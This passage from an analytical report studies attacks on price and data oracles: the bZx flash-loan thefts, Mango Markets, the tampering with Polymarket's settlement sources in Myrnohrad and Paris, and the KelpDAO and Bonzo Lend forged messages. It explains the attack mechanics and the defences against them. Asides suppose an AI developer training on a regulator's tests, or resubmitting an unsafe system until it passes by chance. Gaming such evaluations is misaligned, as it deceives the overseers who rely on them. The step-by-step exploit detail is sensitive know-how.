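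A flash loan also limits what an attacker can lose. If any step goes wrong, the whole transaction fails, every trade in it is undone, and the attacker loses only the transaction fee.

### The two attacks on bZx

bZx offered loans and let customers make leveraged bets, meaning bets with borrowed money, on the prices of cryptocurrencies. Someone attacked it on 15 February 2020, and a second attack followed three days later. Qin and colleagues reconstructed both from the public ledger.

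The first attack used WBTC, a token on Ethereum that stands for bitcoin. It began with five steps in one transaction:

1. The attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH from dYdX, another lending platform.
2. They deposited 5,500 ETH with the lending service Compound and borrowed 112 WBTC.
3. They gave bZx 1,300 ETH as the stake for a bet, with fivefold leverage, that ether would fall against bitcoin. To set up the bet, bZx added its own lenders' money and sold 5,637.62 ETH on Uniswap. The pool there held only 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC. bZx received 51.35 WBTC, and so paid 109.79 ETH for each one when the price before the trade had been 36.55.
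4. The attacker sold the 112 borrowed WBTC into the same pool, where bitcoin was now very expensive, and received 6,871.41 ETH.
5. They repaid the flash loan and had 71.41 ETH left over.

They still owed Compound 112 WBTC and had 5,500 ETH on deposit there. Over the next two days they bought the WBTC in small amounts at ordinary prices for 4,377.72 ETH, repaid the loan and got the deposit back. The profit was 1,193.69 ETH, or a little over $300,000. Qin and colleagues estimate that bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ETH.

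In this attack, bZx paid a price that its own order had distorted, not one that an oracle had misreported. Its contracts contained a check that would have cancelled any trade that left the customer's position worth less than the debt, but the code didn't invoke the check properly. The attack is therefore a failure of execution, the last of the five points in the crop insurance example, although the thief used a thin pool to profit from it.

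The second attack, on 18 February, manipulated an oracle. bZx took its price for sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH, this time from bZx itself, and spent 540 ETH on sUSD at Uniswap and 360 ETH at Kyber. Uniswap's pool had held about 880 ETH, so the purchase more than doubled the price of sUSD there, and the price rose similarly at Kyber. The attacker then spent 3,517.86 ETH on sUSD from Synthetix, where the price had not moved, bringing their total to 1,099,841 sUSD.

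One ETH bought about 268 sUSD in the rest of the market, but only about 108 on the two exchanges bZx used for its price. bZx therefore valued sUSD at nearly two and a half times what it was worth. It lent 6,799.27 ETH against the attacker's tokens, which were worth about 4,099 ETH elsewhere. The attacker repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381.41 ETH, worth more than $600,000, after a transaction fee of about $119.

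The cost of corruption was about 319 ETH, because the attacker spent 4,417.86 ETH on sUSD worth about 4,099 ETH. All of the overpayment was on the two small exchanges. The false price was worth about 2,700 ETH to the attacker, the difference between what bZx lent and what it received as security. The attacker's profit was that 2,700 ETH minus the 319 ETH overpaid.

Qin and colleagues also calculated how much the attackers could have taken. They treated each attack as an optimisation problem, solving for the sums to spend at each step within the rules of the contracts. A laptop can solve a problem like this, and their solver found the best amounts in about 6 milliseconds for the first attack and 13 for the second. They then replayed the second attack with the better amounts on a private copy of the blockchain. It made a profit of 6,262 ETH, or 4,167 ETH when they kept the computation small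 enough to have been practical at the time. The real attacker made 2,381 ETH, a little over half of the smaller figure. Because the ledger is public and the code always gives the same result for the same inputs, an attacker can rehearse in private until the attack is profitable, without the lender getting any warning.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Few people traded its token, MNGO. On 11 October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the platform without a flash loan.

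He bet against himself by buying perpetuals with one account and selling them with another. Perpetuals are contracts with no expiry date that pay the holder whatever a token gains in price and cost the holder whatever it loses. The position covered nearly half a billion MNGO at a few cents each, so each one-cent rise in the price added almost $5 million to the account that had bought and took the same amount from the one that had sold.

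Eisenberg then bought MNGO itself on the exchanges whose prices Mango's oracle used. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's contracts counted the winning account's paper profit as collateral and let him borrow almost everything of value that other users had deposited. When he stopped buying, the price collapsed. The profit had been a claim on his own losing account, which held far too little to cover it.

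The oracle correctly reported MNGO's market price throughout, but one man's buying was driving that price. Drawing the price from several exchanges, the usual remedy for a bad feed, helped little because the token was thinly traded on all of them.

Mango's token holders governed the platform by vote, and Eisenberg first proposed his own terms and voted for them with tokens he had taken. The holders later approved a settlement under which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest as a supposed reward for finding the flaw, and they promised not to seek a criminal investigation. He then said publicly that he was part of a team that had used a "highly profitable trading strategy". The holders' promise did not bind the US government, whose agents arrested him that December.

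### The court case

In 2024 a New York jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, finding too little evidence of a false statement.

DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains the judge's reasoning on fraud. Mango had no terms of service. Users clicked a button marked "borrow", but Judge Subramanian found no evidence that clicking it obliged them to repay, and said the button could as well have been labelled "access collateral". The government argued that by clicking it Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian answered that the platform measured the collateral automatically, so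 Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

Prosecutors appealed. In a filing of 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" plainly implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level until they had repaid. They added that fraud needs no written contract. They also compared Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans, and noted that people controlled the code and had paused it in response to the theft. The user guide seems to be their best evidence, because it bears directly on the obligation the judge could not find. The comparison with a bank is weaker, since a bank loan applicant usually signs statements that could be lies. Searches in October 2026 found no ruling from the appeals court.

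Eisenberg's defence is a version of "code is law", the claim that anything a contract's code permits is allowed. The ruling supports that claim less than it might appear to. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the court treated Mango's functions as relevant only to what Eisenberg did on Mango. The court judged his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. A trader who moves a price on one exchange to exploit a contract elsewhere could therefore still be guilty of manipulation, if prosecutors brought the case in the right court.

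The fraud ruling raises a problem for any rule that acts on a measurement without requiring anyone to vouch for it. A customer who lies to a bank clerk about the value of collateral commits an offence, but Mango never asked borrowers what their collateral was worth. A law that lifted restrictions on an AI system after it passed a set of tests could have the same problem. A developer who trained the system on tests like the regulator's would be submitting accurate scores and might have made no false statement. The drafters could address this by explicitly forbidding such training, or by requiring a named person to sign a statement about how the developer trained the system.

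### When an attack pays

Let V be what the attacker gains if a contract acts on the manufactured report, p the probability that it does so and that the attacker gets away with the money, and C the cost of corruption. An attack pays when the expected gain exceeds that cost:

p × V > C

C includes what the attacker overpays to move the price, fees, the cost of tying up money and any expected punishment. In the second bZx attack, V was about 2,700 ETH and C was about 319 ETH, plus whatever cost the attacker assigned to the risk of arrest. Ignoring that risk, the attack would have been profitable on average even if it had worked only one time in eight and the attacker had lost the 319 ETH every time.

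The attacker would not have lost the overpayment, because a transaction that fails is undone in full. The probability of success therefore hardly matters in a single-transaction attack, and the attacker only has to check whether V is larger than C. At Mango, by contrast, Eisenberg used his own money over most of an hour. He would have lost millions if another trader had sold him a large amount of MNGO or the operators had paused the platform.

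V depends on how much money relies on the report, and the people who run an oracle may not know how much that is, because anyone can write a contract that reads a public price. If ten lenders read the same pool, an attacker needs to move the price only once to rob all of them. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, propose five measures of how safe a depositor's money is and warn that one failure, such as a manipulated oracle, can invalidate all five at once. They therefore advise multiplying the scores in such cases, so that one very bad score pulls down the total, whereas an average would hide it.

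A conventional lender is less exposed because a person can value the collateral and refuse to believe that a little-known asset has gained 1,000% within hours. A lending contract accepts the price it reads. Its operators often can't step in, because many platforms put changes to their settings behind a timelock, a compulsory delay between a decision and its execution. The delay is meant to protect depositors from the operators, but it also prevents the operators from changing the rules during an attack.

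A lender can defend itself in three ways, each of which changes one term of the inequality. It can reduce V by limiting the total that can be borrowed against a token. A contract that lends no more than 200 ETH against the token in the example cannot lose more than 200 ETH on it, however wrong the price. Aave's third version has limits of this kind for each asset. The lender can reduce p with a circuit breaker, which stops the contract from acting when a price moves too far too fast. Or it can raise C by using a price that costs more to move, which is the purpose of averaging over time.

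### Averaging the price over time

A time-averaged price is the mean price over some period, such as the last 150 blocks. On Ethereum, which now adds a block every 12 seconds, that is half an hour. If the normal price is 1 and someone pushes it to 4 for one block, the average is (149 + 4) ÷ 150 = 1.02. A lender using the average would overvalue the collateral by 2% instead of 300%, and the attack would fail if the lender limited loans to 75% of the collateral's value.

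For the loan to be worth more than the collateral's real value, the attacker has to raise the average price by more than a third. If the attacker holds the price at four times normal, this takes 17 of the 150 blocks, or nearly three and a half minutes. During that time, anyone who owns the token can sell it into the pool for far more than its real value, and the attacker has to buy whatever they sell or the price will fall. If other people sell a million tokens, the attacker has to pay roughly 4,000 ETH for tokens worth 1,000 ETH.

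A flash loan doesn't work for this because the usual design records the price that stands between one block and the next, and the borrower has to repay before the block ends. The attacker needs money that can stay in the pool for minutes, and risks losing most of it.

A single extreme value can still pull up an ordinary average. If the attacker raises the price to 51 times normal for one block, the average is (149 + 51) ÷ 150, or a third above normal. In the example pool this would take about 6,100 ETH, and the attacker would also have to stop anyone else from trading in the next block before taking the money out again. The third version of Uniswap instead uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the prices together and takes the root. To raise this mean by a third, an attacker would have to push the price in one block to more than a billion billion times normal, or hold it at four times normal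 for 32 blocks, compared with 17 for the ordinary average.

The remedy makes the report slower, so the report is wrong whenever the true price changes quickly. If a token loses half its value on bad news, the half-hour average has fallen by only 5% fifteen blocks (three minutes) later. Anyone can then buy the token at 50% of its old price, deposit it with a lender that values it at 95%, and borrow about 71% of the old price. The lender loses money even though nobody manipulated the price. A longer average costs more to manipulate but lags further behind, so a lender has to choose between more risk of manipulation and more risk of an outdated price. Circuit breakers have a similar drawback, because stopping a contract during a genuine crash also stops the liquidations that protect the lenders.

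Averaging would also have protected Mango less than bZx, because Eisenberg kept the price up for minutes rather than the few seconds that a single transaction takes. A price that stays at thirteen times its normal level for ten minutes raises the half-hour average to five times normal. A much longer average might have limited the damage, but Mango's more basic mistake was to accept as collateral a token whose price one person could multiply with a few million dollars.

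Xiong and colleagues combine several of these defences and add trusted hardware, which proves that a price came from its source unaltered. In their simulated attacks, the combination reduced the price error from about 56% to under 5%. This is encouraging for attacks like those on bZx, but the simulated attacks did not adapt to the defence as a real attacker would. The hardware would not have helped at Mango, where every price did come unaltered from its source.

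How the oracle gets its data affects the same trade-off. Xiong and colleagues describe two designs. In Chainlink, the largest oracle network, many operators watch prices outside the blockchain and publish a new value when the price has moved by a set amount or a set time has passed. In Pyth, which draws on more than 90 data providers, users fetch a signed price when they need it, and updates take less than half a second. A fast feed leaves little room to exploit an outdated price, but it passes on a manipulated one just as quickly. Combining prices from many exchanges protects an asset like ether well, because a thief would have to move a large market in many places at once.

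### The losses

*Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven large thefts between October 2020 and April 2022 that used flash loans. The table adds the bZx and Mango thefts to these seven and covers no others, so its totals are minimums.

| Year | Victims | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | bZx (twice), Harvest Finance | about $25 million |
| 2021 | Alpha Homora, XToken, PancakeBunny, Belt Finance, Cream Finance | $441 million |
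| 2022 | Beanstalk Farms, Mango Markets | about $292 million |

The jump after 2020 partly reflects how much more money the contracts held. Single cases also dominate the yearly figures. PancakeBunny's $200 million is almost half of the 2021 total, and such valuations are uncertain because the stolen token often loses most of its value during the theft.

Some thieves use flash loans to fund attacks that don't manipulate a price. At Beanstalk, the borrower used the money to acquire a majority of the votes for a few seconds and passed a proposal that sent them the platform's funds. *Security Analysis of DeFi* also describes thefts at Grim Finance and Popsicle Finance that exploited program logic. At Grim Finance, the thief called a contract again before it had finished updating its records, and at Popsicle Finance, the thief claimed the same rewards twice.

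Xiong and colleagues conclude from earlier studies of real incidents that attackers rarely rely on price manipulation alone, and that they frequently use a flaw in one contract to alter the price another contract reads. Zbandut and Goldstein add that the risk of code failure grows faster than the number of contracts a service depends on. Even a lender with an excellent price feed is exposed to failures in the other contracts that its own contract calls.

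Some of the largest recent thefts did not involve manipulating market prices. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, about twice the total in the table, by tricking the people who approved its transfers. At KelpDAO, Bonzo Lend and Ostium, contracts accepted false messages as genuine. These cases suggest that keys, program logic and the bridges that carry messages between blockchains have become more attractive targets than prices, possibly because lenders have learned to avoid thin pools. But a few very large thefts can't establish how much the mix of attacks has changed, and price manipulation still works wherever a lender accepts a token whose price one buyer can move.

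## The Myrnohrad map and the Paris thermometer: false records at the source

The traders who robbed bZx and Mango Markets changed real prices, which the oracles then reported correctly. A thief can also falsify a record without changing what it describes, as the two Colorado farmers did with their rain gauges. Something similar seems to have happened twice on the betting site Polymarket, first with a map of the war in Ukraine in November 2025 and then with an airport thermometer in Paris in April 2026.

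Polymarket is a prediction market, a site that sells contracts paying a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract's price is roughly the traders' estimate of the event's probability, so a price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a chance of about 30%.

### The Myrnohrad map

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes an online map of the front lines in Ukraine, and Polymarket uses it to settle bets on the fighting. One bet was on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of November 2025. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, users put $1.3 million into this market, and the luckiest stood to make a profit of 33,000%, which means they paid about 0.3 cents for each contract.

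On 15 November the map showed Russia in control of a key intersection in Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the change just before 10:48 UTC. After the market paid out, the advance disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft found no indication that Russia had made such an advance, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when it published its article.

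The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), dated 17 November, called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised. ISW said the edit was made on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, and removed before the normal working day began on the 16th. This doesn't match 404 Media's account, because 10:48 UTC is 5:48 a.m. in Washington, most of a day before the night ISW named. Either way, the false advance was gone by the morning of 16 November.

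The statement didn't mention betting. On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from the list of people who make the map, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. ISW did not confirm the firing. The timing suggests that ISW connected him with the edit, but there is no public evidence that he placed a bet or took money from someone who had.

ISW also changed how it publishes the map, which its staff adjust throughout the day. They now post a note when they begin, warning that the map is not the institute's settled assessment while the note is up. When they finish, they replace it with a note that the changes are final. A market could write its rules to pay out only on a map marked as final.

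### Clauses that ignore later reversals

A related market, whose rules are on the data site Struct, asked whether Russia would capture a particular intersection in Myrnohrad by 21 November. The intersection counted as captured if any part of it was shaded red on ISW's map by the deadline. The rules added that "any subsequent loss of control will not be considered".

This clause makes sense because if Russian troops take the intersection on Monday and lose it on Wednesday, they did capture it before the deadline, and the market can pay on Monday without waiting. The clause works as long as the map shows only real captures. When someone removes a false advance from the map, the red shading disappears just as it would after a Ukrainian counter-attack. Neither change affects the payout under the clause, so a false record that lasts an hour has the same effect as a permanent one.

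The clause also gives errors more chances to cause a wrong payment. Suppose that a map is wrong about an intersection 0.1% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a market checks the map every hour for 30 days. The chance of a wrong payment is 0.1% if only the final check counts, but 1 − 0.999^720, or about 51%, if any of the 720 checks can trigger payment. A rule that permanently lifted a ban on an AI system the first time the system passed a test would have the same weakness, since a developer could keep submitting an unsafe system until it passed by luck.

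The rules of the related market exclude "temporary glitches or errors in the map". An unauthorised edit is surely an error, but the exclusion only helps if someone recognises the error before the market pays out. ISW published its statement two days after the Myrnohrad market paid, so the same rule, if that market had it, didn't prevent the payout.

### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket also takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day, in whole degrees. As late as 18 April 2026, its rules, which Struct also records, relied on a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service, but the market took the readings from the website Wunderground.

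On 6 April the temperature stayed around 18°C all afternoon. At about half past six in the evening, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), the reading rose by four degrees in twelve minutes and dropped back five minutes later. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports a peak of 22°C, while Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports 22.5°C. The winning bet, however, was on 21°C, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. A user called Hoaqin, whose account was less than a month old, staked $735 on it and won nearly $14,000, then won another $2,200 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C.

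The second jump, on 15 April, is better documented. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C within 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time, as it would if someone had heated the air around the instruments. A user called xX25Xx had bet $119 that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake, so other traders must have been almost certain that 18°C would be the high.

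Traders bet roughly $1.4 million over the two days, more than twice the usual amount on each. Down (2026), in *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets*, reports that three other accounts made over $280,000 by betting on 19°C on 15 April. This is hard to reconcile with the station's recorded 22°C that day.

The evidence of tampering is strong. No neighbouring station recorded either jump. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine. The agency cited the data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments, but it hasn't said what those findings were.

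Who did it, and how, is still only suspected. Members of weather and betting forums suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor's housing for a few minutes would be enough. xX25Xx deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, which is suspicious but not proof. The bettors may not have been the people at the airport.

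The French police's cybercrime division was investigating the case in late April. On 14 May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described it as possible tampering, and searches in October 2026 found no report of an arrest and no published police finding. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site in July, though the order may be unrelated to the thermometer.

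### Why the attack was cheap

The weather station stood beside a public road behind a one-metre-high fence, and no camera covered it. After the story broke, a small padlock appeared on the door of the sensor's shelter. A Polymarket Discord administrator had earlier assured users that airport stations were better guarded than others.

An attack is profitable when p × V > C. On 15 April, the gain V for one account was $21,398. If someone did tamper with the sensor to win that bet, the cost of corruption C consisted of a heat source, a trip to the airport and the risk of prison. Leaving out the equipment and the risk of prison, the bet would have been profitable on average even if the trick had worked only once in 180 attempts. Heating a thermometer costs the same whether people have bet $10,000 or $10 million on its reading.

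The market was also vulnerable because it used the day's highest temperature, which can only go up. A false spike of a few minutes therefore settles the result in the same way as the Myrnohrad clause, and no later reading can correct it. Four extra degrees for 17 minutes would have raised the 24-hour average by only about 0.05°C, so a market on the average would barely have been affected. Lenders average prices over time for the same reason.

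Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged the first spike at around half past nine that evening. But the amateurs' warning had no effect on the payout, and the bets on 15 April were settled using readings from the same station. Under the rules of a later Paris market, Polymarket's *La température la plus élevée à Paris le 10 juin*, corrections to the record count only until the first reading for the following day appears. After an evening spike, that leaves the weather service a few hours to investigate and publish a revised figure.

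On 19 April, Polymarket changed its source to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. It did not cancel the bets, reverse the payouts or publicly announce the change. Critics quoted in the press pointed out that the new source is also a single station.

### The shutdown website

A prediction market can pay out on a misleading record even when nobody has tampered with it. The political economist Andrew Hall describes one case in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by the blockchain venture capital firm a16z crypto. In autumn 2025, traders bet on when the partial US government shutdown would end. The market's rule depended on when the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, showed the shutdown as over. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, ending the shutdown, but the agency didn't update its website until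 the 13th, for reasons that remain unclear. Traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost their money.

In the market's defense, the rule was public and the payment followed it exactly. A trader who read the rule closely could have bet that the agency would be slow to update its website. But this meant the price reflected the agency's publishing habits as well as the end of the shutdown, and most people who looked at it would have wanted to know only about the shutdown.

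The same reply applies to the other two markets. The Paris market depended on the highest temperature *recorded* at the station, and the related Myrnohrad market depended on whether the map was shaded red. Drafters write conditions this way to prevent arguments, since people can dispute who holds a ruined street but not its colour on a map. But a false record then satisfies the condition. A trader who lost money can only object that the rule meant something else, and on Polymarket such an objection can lead to a vote by the holders of a token.

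### Institutions that never agreed to be oracles

ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting and does not consent to it. Down notes that neither ISW nor Météo-France has any say in whether bettors rely on its reports. The IAEA, by contrast, knew what its report on Iran would trigger.

An institution protects its records against the dangers it knows about. Readers of ISW's map lose little if an error stays up overnight until someone corrects it the next morning. Weather stations, Hallali told DL News, measure the atmosphere and are not built to resist deliberate interference. Once strangers have bet a million dollars on a record, those protections are no longer adequate, and the institution may not know it.

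Down reports that bettors threatened an Israeli journalist over his report of a missile strike near Jerusalem, because nearly $1 million depended on whether Iran had struck Israel that day. False readings can also harm people who never bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the Charles de Gaulle readings for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that a mistake in them can be dangerous.

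If a law lifted a restriction on AI when a university's public test showed a given score, the university would be in ISW's position. Its researchers would have designed the test to inform other researchers, and probably protected it only as well as that purpose required, but a company's product launch would depend on the result.

### Checking a second source

Comparing each false record with another source would probably have exposed it. In Paris, a rule could have taken the middle value from three stations. If one had shown 22°C on 15 April and the other two 18°C, the result would have been 18°C. To change it, an attacker would have had to heat two thermometers in different places on the same evening. At Myrnohrad, the market could have required a second map to show the same thing.

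The related Myrnohrad market did name other sources. If ISW's map became unavailable, the rules allowed the use of DeepStateMap, a rival map, and if both were permanently unavailable, a consensus of credible reporting. But because these sources applied only if ISW's map was unavailable, they provided no protection against a map that was online and wrong.

Comparing sources is difficult because honest sources disagree. On 29 October, shortly before another market settled, ISW's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in Kupiansk, while DeepStateMap and Liveuamap did not. Mapmakers working from incomplete reports will sometimes reach different conclusions about the same street, though some bettors took this difference as a sign of manipulation. Thermometers a few kilometres apart also differ by a degree or so, which is enough to change who wins a bet on whole degrees. A rule that blocked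 payment whenever two sources differed would often block payments that should be made.

A disagreement could instead trigger a delay and an inquiry. Bets on the weather or a town's capture don't need settling within hours. ISW acknowledged the false edit within two days, and French media were reporting Météo-France's complaint by 20 April, five days after the second spike. If Polymarket had held both payouts for a week, it would have known about both problems before paying.

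## KelpDAO, Bonzo Lend and Ostium: false messages accepted as genuine

The false readings from Paris and Myrnohrad came from the weather station and the map that Polymarket's rules named. A contract can also receive a report that its oracle never issued, or one that its oracle issued only because an intruder had tampered with the oracle's data. Between April and July 2026, the token issuer KelpDAO, the lender Bonzo Lend and the exchange Ostium lost about $325 million in total to such reports.

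### How a contract recognises its oracle

Anyone can send a message to a contract, so the contract needs a way to recognise messages from its oracle, usually a digital signature. The oracle's operator holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and the contract uses the public key to check the signature against the message. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. If an intruder changes the price in a signed message, the check fails.

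A valid signature shows that someone signed this exact message with the private key, but not that the message is true or that the key's owner signed it. The contract must also check the signature correctly. KelpDAO's attackers fed false data to the machine that signed messages, Bonzo's attacker found a fault in the check, and Ostium's attacker seems to have obtained the key or access to a system that could use it.

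### What a bridge does

A blockchain cannot read another blockchain or a web page. A bridge, which lets people move assets between blockchains, therefore relies on messages about what has happened on each one.

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which represents ether that its users have deposited to earn rewards. When someone moves 10 rsETH from Ethereum to another blockchain, a bridge locks the tokens in a contract on Ethereum, and a contract on the other chain issues 10 new ones. When someone moves them back, the other chain's contract destroys the new tokens, and the Ethereum contract releases the originals once it receives a message that this has happened.

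According to the research firm OAK Research, such a bridge is solvent only while the rsETH locked on Ethereum at least equals the rsETH issued on all other chains. A forged return message breaks this condition because the contract on Ethereum releases rsETH even though no tokens were destroyed on the other chain. The tokens issued there are then no longer fully backed.

### KelpDAO: one verifier and its data

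KelpDAO's bridge ran on software from LayerZero, a company that carries messages between blockchains. Services called verifiers watch the chain where a message starts, decide whether the event it reports is real and final, and sign a statement for the receiving chain. Each application chooses its verifiers. If it requires two, the receiving contract rejects any message not signed by both. According to the incident report by LayerZero (2026), KelpDAO had once required two verifiers but had changed its settings to require only one, which LayerZero ran.

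On 6 March 2026, the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into running malicious code. They used his login sessions to get into the company's cloud systems, and by 18 April they had altered the software on two of the nodes that the verifier used to read the state of the other chain. The altered nodes gave false answers to the verifier and true answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so no alarm went off.

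The verifier also read from nodes run by outside companies, which the attackers had not altered. From 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attackers flooded these nodes with traffic until they stopped responding, and the verifier fell back on the two altered nodes. About an hour later it signed the forged message, and the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, acknowledges that its verifier "confirmed transactions that never in fact took place".

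The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the theft to North Korea with high confidence, and to the group that robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025 with medium confidence.

LayerZero's report goes through the safeguards one at a time:

| Safeguard | What happened on 18 April |
| --- | --- |
| Several verifiers that must agree | Absent, because KelpDAO required one |
| A wait until the event is final on its own chain | No effect, because the event was invented |
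| Protection of the signing keys | Held |
| Protection of the data that the verifier reads | Failed |
| The contract's check of the signature | Held |

The security firm OpenZeppelin likewise found no bug in KelpDAO's contracts. LayerZero said in its April statement that its protocol "functioned exactly as intended". This is accurate, and it makes the case a clear example of the oracle problem, because the software worked as designed and still accepted a false message.

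The two altered nodes provided little redundancy in practice, because one developer's access led to both. LayerZero described them in April as independent, on separate clusters of machines with no direct connection, and its May report adds that the clusters were in different regions. COIN360, a market data site, reports that KelpDAO cited a review by the analytics firm Chainalysis, which found that one node's answer was enough for the verifier to sign. LayerZero says the attackers had compromised a quorum of nodes. LayerZero has since begun to require agreement among several independent sources, which suggests that the earlier requirement was weak, whichever account is right.

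The companies also disagree about who was responsible for the single verifier. LayerZero first blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice. According to the news site Unchained, KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, and that LayerZero had never made a specific recommendation about it in the channel the two teams had shared since January 2024. The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit* reports that KelpDAO cited an analysis in which 47% of roughly 2,665 LayerZero applications had a single verifier at the time.

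ForkLog (2026) reports that on 8 May LayerZero apologised for its response and acknowledged that using a single verifier for large transactions had been a mistake. Ten days later, LayerZero published a detailed report claiming that KelpDAO had dropped a second verifier. Both sides may be right, since KelpDAO could have weakened its own settings and still ended up with an arrangement that LayerZero treated as normal.

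### The Arbitrum freeze

Some of the proceeds went to Arbitrum, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's twelve-member Security Council can change its core contracts immediately if nine members sign. The council froze about 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, worth $71.1 million, or roughly a quarter of the theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. It had no power over what the thieves held on other chains.

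Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council moved the ether. The council replaced the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in someone else's name. It used this version to send a transaction in the name of the thief's address, which moved the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it. It then restored the original contract, and all three steps took effect together. The remedy worked much as the theft had, because Arbitrum carried out a transfer that the holder of the address had never signed.

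Arbitrum's post dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same time on 20 April. The earlier date fits Arbitrum's announcement late that Monday night, when it was already 21 April in UTC. On that date, the freeze came about 58 hours after the theft. One commenter on Arbitrum's forum had suggested that a response within hours would show the system worked well, while one that took days would be a reason to revisit it.

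Arbitrum defended the freeze by saying that law enforcement had given it information about the thief's identity and that no other user was affected. Several people on the forum added that the money would have been gone before token holders could finish voting. This argument is strong because a thief can move ether in seconds. Another comment, by Robby Greenfield, contrasted the council with the lending service Aave, whose governance he described as too slow to adjust its risk settings after the theft.

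Most critics on the forum approved of this freeze but objected that no published rule covers when the council may do this, who may ask for it or what evidence it needs. One wrote that moving ether without its holder's consent sets a precedent that affects Arbitrum's neutrality. Another commenter replied, in effect, that the council had acted within a narrow scope and left the release of the money to governance. Greenfield's description of the power as effectively unlimited seems more accurate. The members used it narrowly, but with the same nine signatures they could have moved anyone's ether.

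### Bonzo Lend: a signature made of zeros

Bonzo Lend is a lending service on the Hedera blockchain. It took the price of the SAUCE token from Supra, an oracle provider that lets anyone deliver a price as long as Supra's signature comes with it.

The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) summarises Bonzo's preliminary incident report. At about 8:40 p.m. Eastern time on 10 July, an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars. At 8:51 they submitted a SAUCE price written as a 1 followed by 30 zeros. SAUCE was trading near 0.2 HBAR, Hedera's own currency, and the false price was roughly 12 orders of magnitude too high, according to the report. If the feed counted in units of 10^-18 HBAR, as many contracts do, the false price was a trillion HBAR per token, which would have valued the deposit at about $17 trillion. Within seconds the attacker borrowed 6.63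 million USDC (a token worth one dollar) and 34.5 million HBAR in tokenised form, about $9.05 million in all.

The signature on the false price consisted entirely of zeros. A simplified version of the check, with ordinary multiplication, shows why Supra's verifier accepted it. Let k be the private key, g a fixed public number, and h a number that software computes from the message. The public key is P = k × g and the signature is S = k × h. The contract doesn't know k, but it can test whether

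S × g = h × P

because both sides should equal k × g × h. (Real schemes use points on a curve, which stops anyone from finding k by dividing P by g.) If S and P are both zero, each side is zero whatever h is, and the test passes for any message.

The attacker could choose S freely, but P was supposed to come from Supra's stored list of keys. Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, whose anonymous author draws on Supra's post-mortem, explains that the attacker cited an entry beyond the end of the list, and the lookup returned zeros instead of an error. The crop insurance software made a similar mistake when it counted missing readings as zero rain. According to Rekt, Supra concedes that rejecting zeros would have been enough to stop the attack.

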